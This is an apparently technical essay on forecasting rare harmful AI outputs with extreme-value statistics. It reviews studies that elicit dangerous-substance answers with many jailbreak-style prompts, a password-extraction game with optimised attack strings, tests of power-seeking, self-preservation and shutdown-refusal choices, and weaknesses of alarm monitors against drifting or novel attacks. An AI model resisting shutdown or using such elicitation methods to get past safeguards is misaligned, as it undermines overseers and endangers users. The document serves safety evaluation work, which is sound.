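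One method for choosing the threshold tries many candidates. For each one, it repeatedly resamples the values above it, fits the curve to each resample, and measures the average gap between the fitted quantiles and the resampled ones. It then picks the threshold with the smallest gap. The paper that proposed this method also found that when analysts treat a chosen threshold as if it were known in advance, their confidence intervals for high levels contain the true value much less often than they should. Repeating the choice of threshold on resampled data brought the intervals close to their stated coverage.

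Belzile and Davison compared methods on simulated data and found that none was clearly best. In samples of 2,000 items, the best threshold for estimating the level that one item in 1,000 exceeds usually lay between the 87th and 90th percentiles, which leaves 200 to 260 exceedances. A threshold this low worked best because the extra exceedances improved precision by more than they added bias. A larger sample should use a smaller share of its items, so the same percentile would not suit every log.

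Fourteen methods based on the generalized Pareto distribution, applied to summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016, chose thresholds that left from 34 to 663 rainy days above them. Their estimates of the shape parameter ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, yet their 100-year levels were all between 108 and 125 mm in a day.

That agreement offers limited reassurance, because the record covers 139 summers and estimating a 100-year level requires little extrapolation. One fit with a ξ of 0.08 gives 109.5 mm and another with a ξ of 0.24 gives 124.6 mm, a difference of 14%. At 10,000 years, the same fits give about 220 mm and 400 mm. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations and deploys to a million is also extrapolating far beyond the data, by a factor of 100, and should expect a disagreement over ξ to matter as much.

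### The Hill estimator

When an analyst is sure that a tail is heavy, a simpler estimate of ξ is available. The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975, uses the k highest scores and a positive threshold u just below them:

estimated ξ = average of log(score / u) over the k scores

For scores of 12, 15 and 20 above a threshold of 10, the logarithms of the scores divided by the threshold are 0.18, 0.41 and 0.69. Their mean, 0.43, is the Hill estimate of the tail parameter ξ. The estimator's large-sample variance is ξ²/k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With 100 such scores and a true ξ of 0.2, the standard error is 0.02, compared with 0.12 for a maximum-likelihood fit of the generalised Pareto distribution.

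Much of this precision comes from assuming that ξ is positive. The Hill estimator cannot return a negative value, so it indicates a heavy tail even for scores with an upper limit. It also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to the threshold and to every score in the example leaves the spread of the scores unchanged but lowers the estimate from 0.43 to 0.05. This matters for graders because a danger scale from 0 to 10 could just as well run from 100 to 110.

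For the Padova rainfall, Hill estimates were mostly around 0.3, higher than any of the maximum-likelihood estimates. The corresponding 100-year levels ranged from 48 to 348 mm, depending on how the threshold was chosen. The lowest level is wrong, since 41 days in the record had more than 48.5 mm of rain.

### Extremes that arrive together

Both theorems assume independent items, but high scores often come in runs, as when one user keeps trying to break a model's safeguards. The extremal index, θ, measures this clustering. It lies between 0 and 1 and is usually interpreted as 1 divided by the average number of values above a high threshold in each cluster. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) gives an example in which extremes typically come in clusters of three and θ is 1/3.

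If F is the share of items that score at or below a high level, the chance that none of n items exceeds it is approximately

F^(θn)

instead of F^n. For maxima, n clustered items therefore behave like θn independent ones. Suppose one item in a million exceeds some level. Among a million independent items, the chance of at least one exceedance is 63%. If exceedances come in threes, the expected number is still one, but the chance of seeing any falls to 28%.

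*On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) notes that, under broad conditions, maxima have the same limit form with clustering as they would for independent items, and the extremal index θ accounts for the difference. It also cites a counterexample in which 1/θ is not the average cluster size, so interpreting 1/θ that way requires further conditions.

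The design effect for correlated items does not capture clustering among extreme scores. In a log where most conversations are unrelated, the overall correlation may be close to zero even though a few persistent users produce nearly all the extreme scores.

Analysts can estimate θ from the gaps between exceedances, because clustered exceedances produce many very short gaps and a few long ones. Traditionally, analysts keep only the highest score in each cluster and fit the curve to those scores. Skipping this step can bias the forecast and make it look too precise. When Belzile and Davison simulated series in which neighbouring values were correlated, fits that ignored the correlation greatly overestimated high levels.

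### Scores that strain the theory

#### Five possible values

Many language-model graders rate each conversation with a whole number from 1 to 5. In a long log that includes some 5s, the maximum is 5. Shifting or rescaling the maximum can't produce one of the three limit forms, because it takes only a single value. Above a threshold of 3, every excess is either 1 or 2, and two distinct values are far too few to show the shape of a curve.

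If the log contains no 5s, the theory doesn't justify extrapolating their frequency from the numbers of 2s, 3s and 4s, because it doesn't imply that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Such a grader provides only a few yes-or-no labels (whether the score is at least 2, at least 3, and so on), and the rule of three is the right tool for the highest one.

Fine rounding does less harm. Belzile and Davison found that it had little effect on most methods of choosing a threshold, although some methods that compare the data with unrounded simulations gave misleading results. An analyst can also account for the rounding in the fit by treating a recorded 7 as any value between 6.5 and 7.5. With a language-model grader, the analyst can get a finer score by averaging the five ratings, each weighted by the probability the grader gives it.

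#### Scores with an upper limit

The shape parameter, ξ, depends on the scale used to score inputs. Suppose an input's elicitation probability, p, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Because p cannot exceed 1, its tail is bounded, and ξ is −1. The transformed score −log(1 − p) has an exponential tail, with a ξ of 0, and 1/(1 − p) has a Pareto tail, with a ξ of 1. All three scores rank the inputs in the same order, so an analyst cannot conclude from ξ alone that a model's failures are heavy-tailed.

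The choice of scale also affects whether the standard formulas for the uncertainty of σ and ξ work. They require ξ to be above −0.5, so they fail for the uniform probabilities but not for the transformed scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, examined the tails of four scores in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. The scores included reply length and the output of a toxicity classifier. Three of the four had tails that thinned out ever faster near the top, much like a distribution with an upper limit. Forecasts that assume an exponential tail, such as the one Jones and colleagues proposed, tend to be too high for scores like these.

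That mistake at least errs on the side of caution. Estimating ξ from the data can cause a more dangerous error, because any negative estimate implies a maximum possible score. In the row of the table where ξ is −0.2, no score can exceed u + 5, so an event that requires a score of u + 6 has a fitted probability of exactly zero. Yet the same 100 exceedances may be equally compatible with an exponential tail, which gives a rate of 25 per million.

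#### The normal distribution

The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, so its ξ should approach zero as the threshold rises, but it does so too slowly for the limit to be of much practical use. Belzile and Davison fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to ten million simulated normal values above each of three thresholds. The fitted ξ was −0.123 above the 90th percentile, −0.117 above the 95th and −0.088 above the 99th.

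For a normal distribution, an analyst who fixed ξ at zero, its correct limiting value, would estimate rare levels less accurately than one who let it vary. The 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the true one-in-a-million level is 2.43 standard deviations above that percentile. An exponential tail with the correct average excess puts it 3.12 above the percentile, a level that only about one item in 40 million exceeds. The curve with a ξ of −0.088 puts it about 2.33 above, which is slightly too low but much closer.

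The fitted curve works here even though its ξ is "wrong" and it implies a false ceiling at about 6.5 standard deviations. Belzile and Davison found that such fits closely follow the true distribution down to about one in 10,000 exceedances, which is one in a million of all items when the threshold is the 99th percentile. Further out, the false ceiling begins to make the fit inaccurate. With 100 exceedances instead of ten million, the uncertainty in ξ would hide the whole effect.

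For other distributions in the Gumbel family, the error is in the opposite direction. When scores are lognormal, meaning their logarithms are normal, a fit to the scores above the 99th percentile still gives a ξ of 0.22. A fit to the scores above the 80th percentile with ξ fixed at zero puts the level exceeded by one item in 1,000 at half its true value.

#### A rare component that the sample missed

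The most serious difficulty for AI safety arises when the dangerous conversations differ in kind from the ordinary ones. Suppose the thirty events in the log of a million conversations all involve one unusual attack, and that without it the model's scores would stay low. A sample of 10,000 conversations will probably contain no instance of the attack. The analyst can then fit a smooth tail to ordinary conversations, check it carefully, and still get a forecast that doesn't account for the attack.

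Schwarzer and Niekum give the general calculation. If the rare kind makes up a share r of all items, the chance that a test of n items misses it and a deployment of N items includes it is approximately

e^(−nr) × (1 − e^(−Nr))

This is large whenever nr is well below 1 and Nr is well above 1, which is common when a small test precedes a large deployment. Letting ξ vary does not help, because the curve is still fitted only to the ordinary items.

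The theorems still hold in this case. Far enough into the tail, nearly every conversation is of the rare kind, and the limit describes that kind. But at most a few conversations in 100,000 would exceed a threshold high enough for the attack to dominate, so collecting 100 exceedances would take more than 3 million conversations. The rule of three still holds for the clean sample, but any figure below its bound taken from the fitted tail assumes that the worst conversations are extreme versions of ordinary ones.

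### SPOT, an alarm level that updates itself

A fitted tail can be used to set alarms as well as to forecast. Siffer and colleagues introduced SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold) in 2017. It monitors a stream of scores and raises an alarm at any score that should be extremely rare. *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (2023), which covers the monitoring of large computer systems, calls SPOT the first use of extreme-value theory to detect anomalies in a single series of measurements. Other detectors also use extreme-value theory to set their alarm levels.

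The user chooses how rare a score must be, say one in m. SPOT takes an initial batch of scores, fits the generalized Pareto distribution above a high threshold u, and sets the alarm at the return level for m. *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024), which applies SPOT to household electricity readings, describes what happens to each new score:

1. A score below u is normal.
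2. A score between u and the alarm level is a peak. It causes no alarm, but SPOT adds it to the data and updates the alarm level.
3. A score above the alarm level causes an alarm, and SPOT leaves it out of the fit.

The last rule stops a burst of attacks from raising the alarm level and hiding later attacks. But if the level starts too low, the rule also makes SPOT discard the highest normal scores, which would have corrected it.

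A developer could run SPOT on a grader's scores for a million conversations a day, with m set to a million so that normal traffic causes one false alarm a day. Suppose the initial batch has 10,000 conversations and u is the 98th percentile, leaving 200 exceedances. If the true tail is exponential, the estimate of ξ could easily be −0.14. Even with the correct σ, the alarm would then go off about 94 times a day. If the estimate were 0.14, the alarm would hardly ever go off. These errors should shrink quickly because each day adds about 20,000 exceedances, but only if the scores are independent and their distribution stays the same.

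Later studies have often added safeguards. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses a related method that refits the tail in each time window. It requires at least 30 exceedances before fitting and lets the alarm level change by no more than 5% from one window to the next. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's level by a further factor, so the chosen value of m no longer describes how often normal scores should cause an alarm. Its detection results also leave out the initial batch, so they don't cover the start-up period.

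These applications are weak evidence that the method works for very rare events. The spacecraft study sets its alarm at the top 1% of scores, which an analyst could read directly from the data without fitting a tail. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which uses a generalized Pareto fit to detect changes in data streams, checks false-alarm rates of one in 100 and one in 1,000. It states that the method could in principle reach rates too low to appear in the sample, but that it did not test this. A developer who wants a false-alarm rate of one in a million would be relying on that untested range.

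SPOT also assumes that normal scores keep the same distribution, so drift is a problem. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes DSPOT, a variant by Siffer and colleagues that subtracts a moving average of recent normal scores before applying the same rules. This handles a gradual shift in the average but not a change in the spread or shape of the scores. If a model slowly becomes more dangerous across all its conversations, the moving average rises too and DSPOT raises no alarm, whereas a CUSUM chart with a fixed reference value would add up the small increases.

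## Forecasting the worst case from a small test

A developer sends a model 1,000 inputs, reads one reply to each and finds no event. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so a deployment of 100,000 similar inputs could produce 300 events. But the inputs probably differed in risk. Some may have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing an event and others one in 10,000, and a count of zero doesn't show these differences. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use them to forecast how likely the worst input in a much larger deployment is to produce an event.

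The Gumbel-tail method scores each input by p, the probability that it elicits the behaviour, and assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail, as in the Gumbel family. Measuring a p of one in a million by sampling would take millions of replies to a single input. But if the event is one exact sentence, the developer can calculate its probability without sampling, from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

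### From ten close calls to a forecast

With natural logarithms throughout, the method has six steps:

1. Find p for each of the M inputs in the fit set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher score means a more dangerous input.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The i-th highest counts as a score that a share i/(M + 1) of inputs would reach. In a fit set of 1,000, the highest counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 score and the tenth as 1 in 100.
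4. Fit a straight line through those ten points by least squares: log(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score that one input in n exceeds: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert this score back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Step 5 uses the form from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). Equation 5 in the original paper has the wrong sign in front of b, which you can check by solving the line before it.

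Suppose that the line for a fit set of 1,000 passes through p = 10⁻⁶ at the 1-in-100 input and p = 10⁻⁴ at the 1-in-1,000 input. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so making the input ten times rarer multiplies −log p by two-thirds. Two more steps of ten lead to the 1-in-100,000 input:

9.21 × (2/3)² = 4.09, and e^(−4.09) = 0.017

For this line, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. The forecast is that the worst input in a deployment of 100,000 inputs will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. With the sign error, the forecast would be 99.6%.

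With the double logarithm, the forecast for p approaches 1 but never reaches it. In the example, p itself rises a hundredfold when the input becomes ten times rarer. Extending that trend would give a probability of exactly 1 at the 1-in-100,000 input and more than 1 beyond it.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the points. If the probability at the 1-in-1,000 input were about three times lower, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would fall to 0.3%, and if it were about three times higher, it would rise to 6.4%. The ten points cover only a tenfold range of rarity, and the line has to extend a further hundredfold. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

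### Three kinds of risk from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, and the 1.7% is a forecast of it. Another is behaviour frequency, the share of inputs whose elicitation probability is above a threshold. The analyst forecasts it by finding the rarity at which the line crosses that threshold. In the example, one input in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%, and one in 2.4 billion has a probability above 50%.

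Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one event in a deployment. To estimate it, the analyst simulates a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the fit set for ordinary inputs and the line for the rarest ones. If the example's line holds for all the inputs that matter, the forecasts are as follows.

| Inputs in deployment | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
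| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

Aggregate risk is much higher than worst-query risk because the small probabilities of many inputs add up. At least one of a million inputs would probably produce an event, even though the model would almost always answer the worst of them safely. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data.

Worst-query risk matters more when someone can reuse an input. An attacker who found the input with a 1.7% chance of a harmful reply and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one. Behaviour frequency is the most useful of the three measures for a developer looking for inputs that reliably make the model fail.

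In the example, the method also adds a lot to a clean count. A 12% aggregate risk corresponds to about 0.13 expected events in 100,000 inputs, while the rule of three, which uses only the clean count, allows up to 300. As with any fitted tail, the lower figure depends on the line continuing beyond the test data.

### Tests on requests for dangerous information

The main experiment used questions about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The researchers discarded any prompt that contained a key word from the answer. They then measured how likely two Claude models and their two base models were to produce one fixed sentence giving the answer.

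The researchers drew fit sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared each forecast with the result in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the fit set and extrapolated from it. They call this the log-normal method because it assumes −log p is lognormal. It relies mainly on ordinary inputs, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten most dangerous.

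The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but most forecasts did better, and 72% of those for worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues put that share at 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

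Some of those misses would do no harm. The plotted results include probabilities as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and no developer needs to know whether a sentence has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻²⁷. The average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. Nearly all the true values are close to zero, so a method that always forecast zero would also do well by that measure.

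The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. But their method estimates the threshold probability that one input in n exceeds on average. The highest of n inputs exceeds that threshold 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate would be too low that often. The 34% therefore shows a stronger tendency to overestimate than the comparison with 50% suggests.

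Increasing the fit set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, while the log-normal method's error fell by only 0.08. There is less evidence for the largest deployments. With 100,000 prompts per substance, the researchers could form only one separate pair of fit and deployment sets for a deployment of 50,000 or more, so each average for those sizes is based on at most 76 forecasts (19 substances and four models).

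For behaviour frequency, the researchers counted a key word at the right point in the fixed sentence as an event, because whole sentences rarely reached the thresholds of 10% to 90%. They made forecasts only when the fit set gave no direct estimate of the frequency. Averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random fit sets halved the error, from 0.8 orders of magnitude to 0.4. So about half of the error came from which prompts happened to be in the fit set, and a developer with only one fit set cannot average that part out.

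### Any useful answer, and choices between A and B

A model can give the same dangerous information in many different sentences, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any reply that contained the key word as an event. They estimated each elicitation probability by sampling 100 replies, or 500 where hardly any prompts had produced an event.

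The forecasts covered deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, and their average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the fit set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about three. When the highest probability was below 50% in the fit set but above 50% in the deployment set, the method forecast the crossing 75% of the time. This figure is the method's sensitivity, and it doesn't measure how often the method forecasts a crossing that doesn't happen.

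This version is closer to what a developer wants to know, but a fit set of 1,000 prompts with 100 replies each requires 100,000 replies, ten times as many as answering all 10,000 deployment prompts once. It also can't measure small probabilities. In the worked example, 100 replies to the most dangerous inputs would almost certainly contain no event, giving an estimated probability of zero and a score of minus infinity. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping unpromising inputs early, since only the ten highest scores matter, or estimating small probabilities by importance sampling.

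The other main experiment tested for misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job) across 21 fields such as sales and medicine. It also wrote 107 questions, each with two possible answers, one of which showed power-seeking, self-preservation or an attempt to copy itself elsewhere. One question asked whether the model would accept a temporary shutdown for updates. Each system prompt was an input, and its elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

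The Gumbel-tail method forecast the highest such probability with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Its advantage was smaller in the cases where a forecast would be most useful, when no system prompt in the fit set made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. For scores that combined ten questions, the log-normal method was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.07.

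These results are weaker evidence about misaligned actions than the name suggests. The same model wrote the system prompts and questions, then answered the questions. Choosing between two letters is also very different from taking an action with tools. Jones and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn that answers to such questions may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts. The experiment does show that the method can work for inputs that nobody wrote as attacks.

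In a third application, the researchers asked whether they would find more dangerous prompts by spending a fixed budget on many prompts written by a cheap model or on a few written by an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the option that was better more often would have been right in 54%. The forecasts were more accurate when the choice made a large difference, picking correctly in 79% of the settings where the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

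### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum derived the sources of error in these forecasts mathematically. They subtract the highest score in the deployment set from the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. For large fit sets, the error splits approximately into a rank term, a curvature term and an occupancy term.

#### The rank term

The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score. Its true rarity varies from sample to sample, but averages about 1 in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The error is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, which the method treats as 1 in 100 when the average is about 1 in 105. The method therefore understates how rare the highest scores are, which on average makes the line climb too fast.

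The resulting bias is the same for every model if we measure it in units of the tail's local slope, which is how much the score rises when inputs become 2.7 times rarer. With ten points in the fit, the average bias is 0.79 units when the deployment is ten times the size of the fit set, 1.53 units when it is 100 times the size, and 2.26 units when it is 1,000 times the size. In the worked example, a bias of 1.53 units would give a forecast of 1.7% when the true worst-query risk is about 0.5%.

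This fits the original experiments, which also tended to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum call this the safety-favourable direction. An analyst could remove the average bias by assigning slightly different rarities to the ten scores, but the random variation would remain.

#### The curvature term

The forecast is too high if the tail is thinner than exponential, because scores then rise more slowly than the line, and too low if the tail is heavier. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the random noise in the rank term, but it can increase the curvature term because the line then covers a longer stretch of a curve.

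#### The occupancy term

The forecast can also be too low because the deployment set contains a rare and dangerous kind of input that the fit set lacks. This can happen with any fitted tail, and it increases the shortfall by the gap between the worst ordinary input and the worst rare one.

Overestimates from the rank term can hide this problem. A developer who checks forecasts against past deployments might find them slightly too high and conclude that the method tends to overestimate risk. Those checks would not reveal that the forecast could be too low by any amount when a deployment contains a new kind of attack.

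### Changing the model to suit the forecast

A better forecasting formula won't help if the ordinary inputs contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the formula fixed and train the model until the formula predicts its behaviour accurately. At each step, they randomly split a pool of inputs into a fit set and a deployment set, use the fit set to forecast the model's behaviour on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecasting error.

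A model could make such forecasts accurate by becoming equally dangerous on every input. To discourage this, the researchers block any adjustment that would reduce the forecast error by raising an input's risk. They also randomly split the inputs into two new sets each time, because with a fixed split the model learned to treat the inputs in one set differently from those in the other.

One test of the idea used a password game. The system prompt gives the model a password and tells it not to reveal it, and each input is an attempt to extract it. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's reply begins with the password. Most inputs used hand-written tricks, but about 3 in 1,000 ended in a string of characters that a search algorithm had optimised to defeat the model. With 44 inputs in each fit set and 891 in each deployment set, these optimised attacks were nearly always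 missing from the fit set and present in the deployment set.

Training with the new method on 33 passwords reduced the squared forecast error on seven new ones by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to leak less, or applying a simple correction to the forecasts without changing the model, each reduced it by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes an accurate forecast of it unnecessary. The more useful result may be that the new method changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much as direct training did.

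In the other experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without entering traps. Ordinary layouts had no traps, but about 1.5 in 1,000 layouts were full of them. The risk score was how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to do its task better. Predictability training did better only when the researchers also applied a linear correction to the forecasts. With that correction, it reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for task training.

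Both experiments trained the model on the kinds of rare input that later appeared in the test. The test passwords were new, but the attack methods had all appeared in training, so the results don't show that the training would help with an attack that no one has thought of. The results also come from small models. When an 8-billion-parameter model replaced the 0.6-billion-parameter one, the improvement in the password game was only 1.44-fold over three runs, partly because the forecasts for the larger model were better to begin with.

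### Tails in real conversations

The password game and the grid were built to make the forecast fail. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on natural inputs, the WildChat conversations. The table gives the average error, in the same units as before, when they used 5,000 scores to forecast the highest of 50,000. The rank term alone should produce an error of +0.79.

| Score | Average forecast error |
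|---|---|
| Output of a toxicity classifier | +2.46 |
| Reply length | +1.85 |
| Average improbability of each word in the reply | +0.83 |
| Probability of an offensive first word | +0.35 |
| Total improbability of the reply | −0.66 |

Only the third score behaves roughly as the rank term predicts. The tails of the classifier scores and reply lengths thin out near the top, so the forecasts for both were much too high. Forecasts were too low on average only for the last score, and individual forecasts of it were far off in both directions.

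The direction of the error can also change with the test. Schwarzer and Niekum ran eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast of the offensive-word score was too low for every model. In a case they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. A version of their training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3.

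For one of the smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B, the forecasts from 250 toxic prompts were therefore often too low, while those from 5,000 flagged or toxic prompts were slightly too high on average. A developer could not have known the direction of the error in advance. A developer can check for such errors by splitting the fit set, forecasting the larger part from the smaller, and seeing whether the forecasts are too high or too low, although this can't detect a kind of input that is missing from both parts.

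### When the users change

Jones and colleagues assume that the fit set and the deployment inputs come from the same distribution. But users change their habits, and attackers deliberately adapt their inputs. An attacker who learns that one phrasing nearly worked will send variations of it, so later inputs will be more dangerous than earlier ones.

Part of this problem is simple to correct. If all the most dangerous inputs become ten times as common, a deployment of 100,000 queries will resemble one of a million under the old conditions. In the worked example, this would raise the worst-query risk from 1.7% to 6.5%. A developer can repeat the forecast with several such multipliers and check whether the conclusion changes. However, no multiplier can represent a new kind of attack, which would make the occupancy term wrong.

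Jones and colleagues reply that past traffic or a small trial release can supply representative inputs, and that a developer can keep updating the forecast after release. The highest elicitation probability so far would then be a running measure of how close the model has come to an event. This is a good answer to gradual change, but it is less convincing for a single catastrophic failure, because the first input of the new kind might itself cause the failure.

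They also compare their method with searching directly for the worst input. A search algorithm may find failures that no user would trigger, and if it searches the wrong inputs, it may miss failures that users would trigger. The two approaches rely on different assumptions, so a developer has reason to use both. If a search finds an input that resembles what real users send, that input is also a kind of evidence that the fit set lacks.

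### Whether the Gumbel form is justified

Extreme-value theory allows three families of tail, and the method assumes one of them. Jones and colleagues defend this choice by analogy with training, in which a language model's error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. They reason that drawing more inputs and keeping the most dangerous is also a kind of optimisation. They present this as intuition, and most of the support for the choice comes from the accuracy of the forecasts.

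The transformation gives the method a better foundation than an arbitrary score would. If some inputs have elicitation probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, and inputs thin out smoothly as the probability approaches 1, the double-logarithmic score has an exponential tail. But that argument applies only near p = 1, and a fit set whose highest probabilities are around one in 10,000 is far from there. If the elicitation probability can never exceed, say, 30%, the score has an upper limit and the line will eventually be too high.

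An analyst could estimate the shape parameter from the data instead of fixing it, and Jones and colleagues suggest testing the fit of each family. With only ten scores, such a test would have very little power.

### What the probabilities measure

Most of the published accuracy figures concern the probability of a fixed sentence or word. The researchers could test so many forecasts because these probabilities take little compute to calculate exactly. But they measure harm only loosely, since a reply can contain a key word and be useless, or be dangerous without it. Angell and colleagues describe these measures as hand-crafted proxies, and base their own forecasts for unseen requests on estimates of how often a judge would call the model's replies harmful.

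In Jones and colleagues' keyword test with sampled replies, the extreme scores often followed the expected line and the forecasts were accurate. The test used one model and extrapolated by a factor of 100 at most. A judge that reads whole replies would be a better measure, but its false positives would affect the forecast. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, no input would appear to have an elicitation probability much below 0.001, and a line fitted through ten such inputs would reflect the judge's errors rather than the model's behaviour.

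### From thousands of inputs to billions

Researchers can check a forecast only by running the deployment it covers, so cost limits how far they can test the method. The longest extrapolation in the original experiments was a factor of about 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they say requires "only … slightly more extrapolation" on a plot with logarithmic axes.

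In Schwarzer and Niekum's formulas, the average bias from the rank term grows by 0.73 units each time the number of inputs in the forecast increases tenfold. In a forecast from 1,000 inputs to a billion, it would reach about 4.5 units, three times its value at 100,000. The worked example's line gives a worst-query risk of 45% for a billion inputs, and subtracting the average bias would reduce that to 17%. The curvature term grows faster, roughly with the square of the distance on the logarithmic axis, so a bend too slight to notice at 100,000 inputs could dominate the forecast at a billion. A larger set of inputs is also more likely to include a rare kind that was absent from the fit set.

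Independent evidence is still scarce. Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the substance experiment, because its materials are not public and recreating them would have meant releasing potentially dangerous prompts. Their own tests come closest to a replication, and the results are mixed. Before any training, the typical error in the password game was about 1.8 orders of magnitude for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 8-billion one. These errors are comparable to those on Claude, even though the game was designed to defeat the method. On the toxic WildChat prompts, which were not designed to defeat it, the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

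## Making rare outputs common, then correcting for it

The Gumbel-tail method needs an elicitation probability for each input, and plain sampling takes too many replies to measure the smallest probabilities. Importance sampling can measure them with far fewer. The analyst draws replies from a proposal model, a version of the model under test (the target) altered so that it misbehaves often, then weights each reply to recover the target's own rate. Analysts use the same correction when they read some parts of a log more densely than others, though in that case they are choosing among existing items rather than generating new ones.

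### Where the weights come from

Let p(x) be the probability that the target writes reply x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is an event and 0 if it isn't. The rate is a sum over every possible reply:

θ = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

θ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The probability of an event under the target equals the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over replies from the proposal, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of reply x under the target and the proposal, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is an event and 0 if not. To estimate this average, the analyst draws k replies from the proposal, adds up the weights, p(x)/q(x), of those that are events, and divides by k. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability, so the analyst can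 calculate p(x) and q(x) by multiplying those probabilities. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every event that the target can.

Suppose the target produces an event once in 10,000 replies and the proposal once in 10, and that every harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the proposal. Each event then has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal contains about 100 events, which gives

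100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001

The number of events typically varies by about 9.5, so the estimate is typically within 10% of the true value. Plain sampling would need 1.1 million replies to be as precise. A sample of 1,000 replies from the target would contain no events 90% of the time.

The best possible proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the rate of harmful replies, so a single reply would be enough to calculate it exactly. But building this proposal would require already knowing which replies are harmful and how likely the target is to produce each one.

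### When the proposal misses part of the target

Real proposals make some harmful replies more likely by a larger factor than others. Suppose half of the target's harmful replies give a dangerous answer outright and half hide it in a story. The proposal might often produce the outright answers but almost never the stories.

| Harmful reply | Probability in the target | Probability in the proposal | Weight |
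|---|---|---|---|
| Outright answer | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0005 |
| Answer hidden in a story | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

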